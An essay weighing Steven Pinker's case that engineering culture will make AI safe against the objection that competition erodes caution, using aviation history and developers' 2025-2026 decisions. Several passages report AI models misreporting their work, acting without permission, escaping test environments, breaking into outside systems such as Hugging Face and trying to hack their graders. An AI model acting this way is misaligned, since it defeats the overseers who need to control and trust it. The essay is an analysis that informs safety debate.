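In Quillette's 2023 interview *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, Pinker rejects the "Realist" theory that states always seek power, and lists treaties on atmospheric nuclear tests, whaling and chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A defender could draw another reply from this, though Pinker does not make it there, that governments able to agree on these treaties could also agree to hold back on AI. But although other countries can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from far away, they cannot tell from outside how thoroughly a laboratory has tested a model.

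The argument became personal in September 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which AI exterminates humanity. He puts the chance of such an outcome between one in five and one in three. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport, and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth but called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

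In November, Pinker (2026) opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the forecast's "race" ending, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Earlier in that storyline, the leaders of an American company have evidence that their AI is untrustworthy, but they continue because a Chinese rival is close behind. In the opening, Pinker ridicules what the AI does but doesn't discuss the leaders' decision, which a reader could find plausible even if the drones seem absurd.

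### What made older industries safer

Pinker's best evidence remains the long fall in accidental deaths, which he credits to governments as well as engineers. Most of the forces behind it made carelessness more expensive. In 1865 boilers exploded on the riverboat *Sultana* and killed more than a thousand people. The following year a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began to insure boilers, and because it had to pay for explosions, it sent inspectors to prevent them. From 1911 American states made employers compensate injured workers regardless of fault, which gave factory owners a financial reason to put guards on their machines.

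Regulation usually followed deaths. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. It ordered national safety standards for cars in 1966, when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Homes had electricity for decades before engineers developed the ground-fault interrupter, which cuts off the current before a shock can kill. Building codes then began to require it. Many engineers in these industries were competent and well-meaning long before the death rates fell.

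Russell told Pinker in 2020 that biologists who learned to engineer organisms had thought hard about how to prevent new diseases. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments, and by 1976 the US government had issued rules for the laboratories it funded, before anyone had been hurt. This is a better precedent for Pinker than the car or the aeroplane. But most of those scientists worked in universities, a single agency paid for much of the research, and the biotechnology industry had barely begun.

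### The Boeing 737 MAX

Competition can also weaken an existing safety culture. By 2011 commercial aviation had decades of accident investigation behind it, and Boeing's engineers were among the most experienced in the world. That summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order hundreds of the Airbus A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of an existing plane. So Boeing put aside its idea for an entirely new aircraft and fitted larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s.

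The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Airlines wanted to avoid paying to retrain pilots in simulators, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of up to a million dollars per plane if the MAX required that training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157 people.

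In its 2020 findings, the US House transportation committee listed cost and schedule pressure as the first theme and traced it to competition with Airbus. The committee also found that people inside Boeing had seen the danger. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the system, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a single failed sensor would leave the system vulnerable. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees, and in a 2016 survey about four in ten respondents said they perceived undue pressure. This is close to what the competitive-pressure objection predicts, because the organisation kept to its schedule even though engineers had raised the right questions.

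Besides rivalry, the committee blamed mistaken technical assumptions, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance records. Airbus faced the same competition and had no comparable disaster. Competition made shortcuts attractive to Boeing, and the FAA, which relied heavily on Boeing's own staff, failed to stop them.

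Pinker could fairly reply that the system then worked. Investigators found the fault, regulators around the world grounded the plane for over a year and a half, and Boeing lost around $20 billion and replaced its chief executive. But the correction was slow even here. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

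### When the record carries over

For AI to become safer in the same way, its failures must first of all be survivable. Pinker told Walker that many harms "probably can't be anticipated until" the systems that cause them are "actually built". Discovering harms this way is sensible when the first failure is small enough to learn from. A faulty medical chatbot or driverless car fits that description, and for such products the record of older industries supports his view. But that record offers little reassurance about an accident that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake.

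People must also notice the failure and be able to trace it to a cause. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators used the flight recorders to trace the crashes to MCAS. An AI system might give slightly bad advice to millions of people without anyone connecting the results. Even when the harm is obvious, its cause may not be. Pinker himself told Quillette in 2023 that the deep-learning method behind current AI produces an "utterly opaque" system. He expected hybrid designs, with explicit goals that engineers could inspect, to replace it, but the leading systems of 2026 still rely on large neural networks.

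Finally, the resulting rules must bind every competitor. Airbus and Boeing both need approval from American and European regulators to sell planes in those markets, so neither can gain much by moving to a country with lax standards. An AI developer, however, can cause harm before it sells anything, and in other countries. If one country requires months of testing and another requires none, careful developers lose months to careless competitors.

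## How AI developers have behaved under competition

In 2018, when Pinker knew of no projects to build an AGI, nobody could check his forecast against the behaviour of people running such a project. By December 2026, it could be checked against several companies' release decisions, delays and accidents over a period of years.

If Pinker is right, we would expect developers to test dangerous systems and hold back the ones that fail, but if the competitive-pressure objection is right, we would expect them to test less and loosen safeguards when rivals are close. A company can do both in the same year, and when it delays a release, nobody can observe how much longer it would have waited without rivals.

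The evidence also varies in how well it shows that competition caused a decision. A developer's statement that rivals changed its plans is the most direct evidence, though executives may blame rivals for something they wanted to do anyway. A written rule that lets safeguards depend on rivals' conduct shows what a company is prepared to do, even if it never does it. Sometimes the only evidence is that the timing of a decision fits with competitive pressure. In several of the best-known accidents, there is no evidence that competition played any part.

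### Models that developers held back

The best example for Pinker's view came in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October after its own researchers raised concerns. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it acted without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer cancelling a release over safety.

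Russell had said in 2025 that safety divisions at AI companies cannot really stop a release, but in this case safety tests did. OpenAI lost less by holding back than it might have, though, because a model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also announced the decision a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that companies faced new pressure at the time to answer for the abuse of their models. This fits Pinker's account, in which governments as well as engineers make machines safe, but it is weaker evidence of what a company would do without government scrutiny.

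Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held back at an earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

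A six-week delay matters if rivals are close. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, the delay could use up nearly half of a lead over an American rival and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead over a Chinese one.

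The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. By that estimate, the delay would give society little extra time. But Anthropic's stated aim was better security and a better-behaved model, and six weeks of work on those may be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

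Amodei's wish to slow down may also be self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slower one. A leader benefits from rules that keep every company in its current position. That suspicion applies more to his proposals for the whole industry than to a delay by Anthropic alone. But even a selfish leader might slow down alone if the danger were high enough, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

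Russell expected investors to punish this sort of caution by moving their money elsewhere. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence against Russell's argument, especially since the shares had dipped below their issue price the week before.

Like some American companies, the Chinese developer Moonshot has shown restraint. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Moonshot gave up part of a selling point to limit misuse, which we would not expect from the objection. But the previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot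 still released a model far better at hacking than the last one. It then published the weights, which lets other people retrain the model on what Moonshot left out.

### What developers say about their rivals

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from the closed environment in which it was training. The company later said it did so "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. If so, OpenAI was under competitive pressure and, on that occasion, paused despite it.

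OpenAI concluded that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They also defend competition, which they say drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

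Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman, the head of one of the biggest AI companies, for complaining about the pace: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke is a little unfair to a company in a prisoner's dilemma, since its rivals could carry on if it stopped. But OpenAI had paused alone two months earlier, so Altman could evidently do something about the pace.

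Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, while the law that Amodei proposes would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. The gap is a rough measure of how much longer Anthropic would wait if its competitors had to do the same. One explanation is that a company acting alone can be only a fraction as cautious as it thinks the industry should be without falling too far behind. Another is that Anthropic regards the 14 days as an experiment and wants to see how much waiting sets it back before it waits longer.

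In the essay that began this campaign, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In August, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down and hoped to coordinate with other developers. But Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted that an industry-wide agreement could conflict with antitrust law, which exists to make companies compete. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

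Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", but he also argues that competition can make companies more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This answers the objection better than anything Pinker has said, because it relies on competition to make companies careful. However, the evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience, and candidates can reward only what they can see from outside, such as whether a company publishes risk reports. They would have trouble seeing that it had cut a month from its tests.

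### Rules that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further or releases it. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

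The company attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The provision still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

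Anthropic had put a similar provision in its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It wrote that if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

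The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse, because a criminal who can already get help from one company's model gains little when a second company drops its safeguards. It is much weaker for accidents, where each system can fail separately. Each company may think it is adding little to an existing danger, but if a rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a second system with the same, independent chance nearly doubles the total risk, to 19 percent.

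A provision of this kind only gives a company permission, which it might never use. Anthropic went further. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, version 3 dropped that unilateral commitment, on the grounds that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would determine the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

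Here a developer weakened a safety commitment and gave competition as a reason, which is the most direct support in the public record for the objection. Pinker could reply that a company can drop a promise to stop without becoming careless, and that Anthropic delayed a training run later the same year. But in version 3, Anthropic also promises to delay development if its leaders think it is ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic was widely regarded as the leader when it delayed. The policy contains no equivalent promise if Anthropic falls behind, and participants in the AI race experiment became less careful when they were behind.

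OpenAI's framework has also made the company more careful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of 1 September 2026 placed Astra at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first model the company had put there. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The classification obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards before release, even though rivals were working on comparable models.

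### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine its most powerful models. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, recalled having six months and said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

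OpenAI said its test periods were shorter because it had become more efficient, largely by automating tests. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework, which appeared within days of the report, combined automated tests with in-depth reviews. A test that once took a person weeks may now take a machine an afternoon, so a shorter test period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of. A few hurried days of testing could miss dangerous capabilities like those that took two months to find in GPT-4. The evidence that competition caused the change consists of anonymous sources and suggestive timing, and is weaker than Kaplan's explanation of Anthropic's decision.

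### Tests that reached the outside world

Pinker's "code of engineering" assumes that engineers test a system before it comes into contact with the outside world. In summer 2026, several AI models came into contact with the outside world while they were still being tested.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

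OpenAI had a more serious accident when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

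These accidents weaken Pinker's premise but give little support to the objection. He argues that an AI can gain power only if people hand it over, and in a sense people did, but by mistake. An AI agent can escape its test environment because someone set up a computer wrongly, whereas a car on a test track can't reach a public road that way, so tests of these agents need the kind of safeguards that Pinker expects engineers to add before deployment. A company with no rivals could have made the same mistakes. Haste may have contributed, but neither company mentions it in its explanation.

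OpenAI's response looks more like the feedback that Pinker describes. Within weeks it had put its largest training run on hold and paused other training for about two weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety work. It required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing a run needs, so a rival that skips it can do about a fifth more training on the same machines. Nobody has shown that a company has skipped monitoring for that reason, but the advantage is large enough to tempt one.

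The correction worked because the damage was small. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, came to a related conclusion in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

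This is awkward for Pinker, who credits engineers' care with making technology safe. METR's view suggests that Anthropic's models have avoided serious harm more because their safeguards haven't yet been severely tested than because they were carefully engineered. Amodei says that capabilities have been growing drastically faster since the summer. METR's finding doesn't show that competition caused the shortcomings, but it does suggest that the lack of serious harm so far is little evidence that the safeguards would work on more capable models.

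### Governments in the race

Governments could relieve the pressure on companies by making all of them wait, but the United States government has also cited international competition as a reason not to. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order described a race with adversaries for supremacy and said that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

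Six months later the same administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. A government that talks about winning can still slow a company down when it thinks the danger is close enough. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Its Accord on Super Intelligence also encouraged American companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic had already agreed to do.

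The race between states also limits how much companies are willing to slow down. Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The Allies began work on the atomic bomb out of a similar fear.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it.
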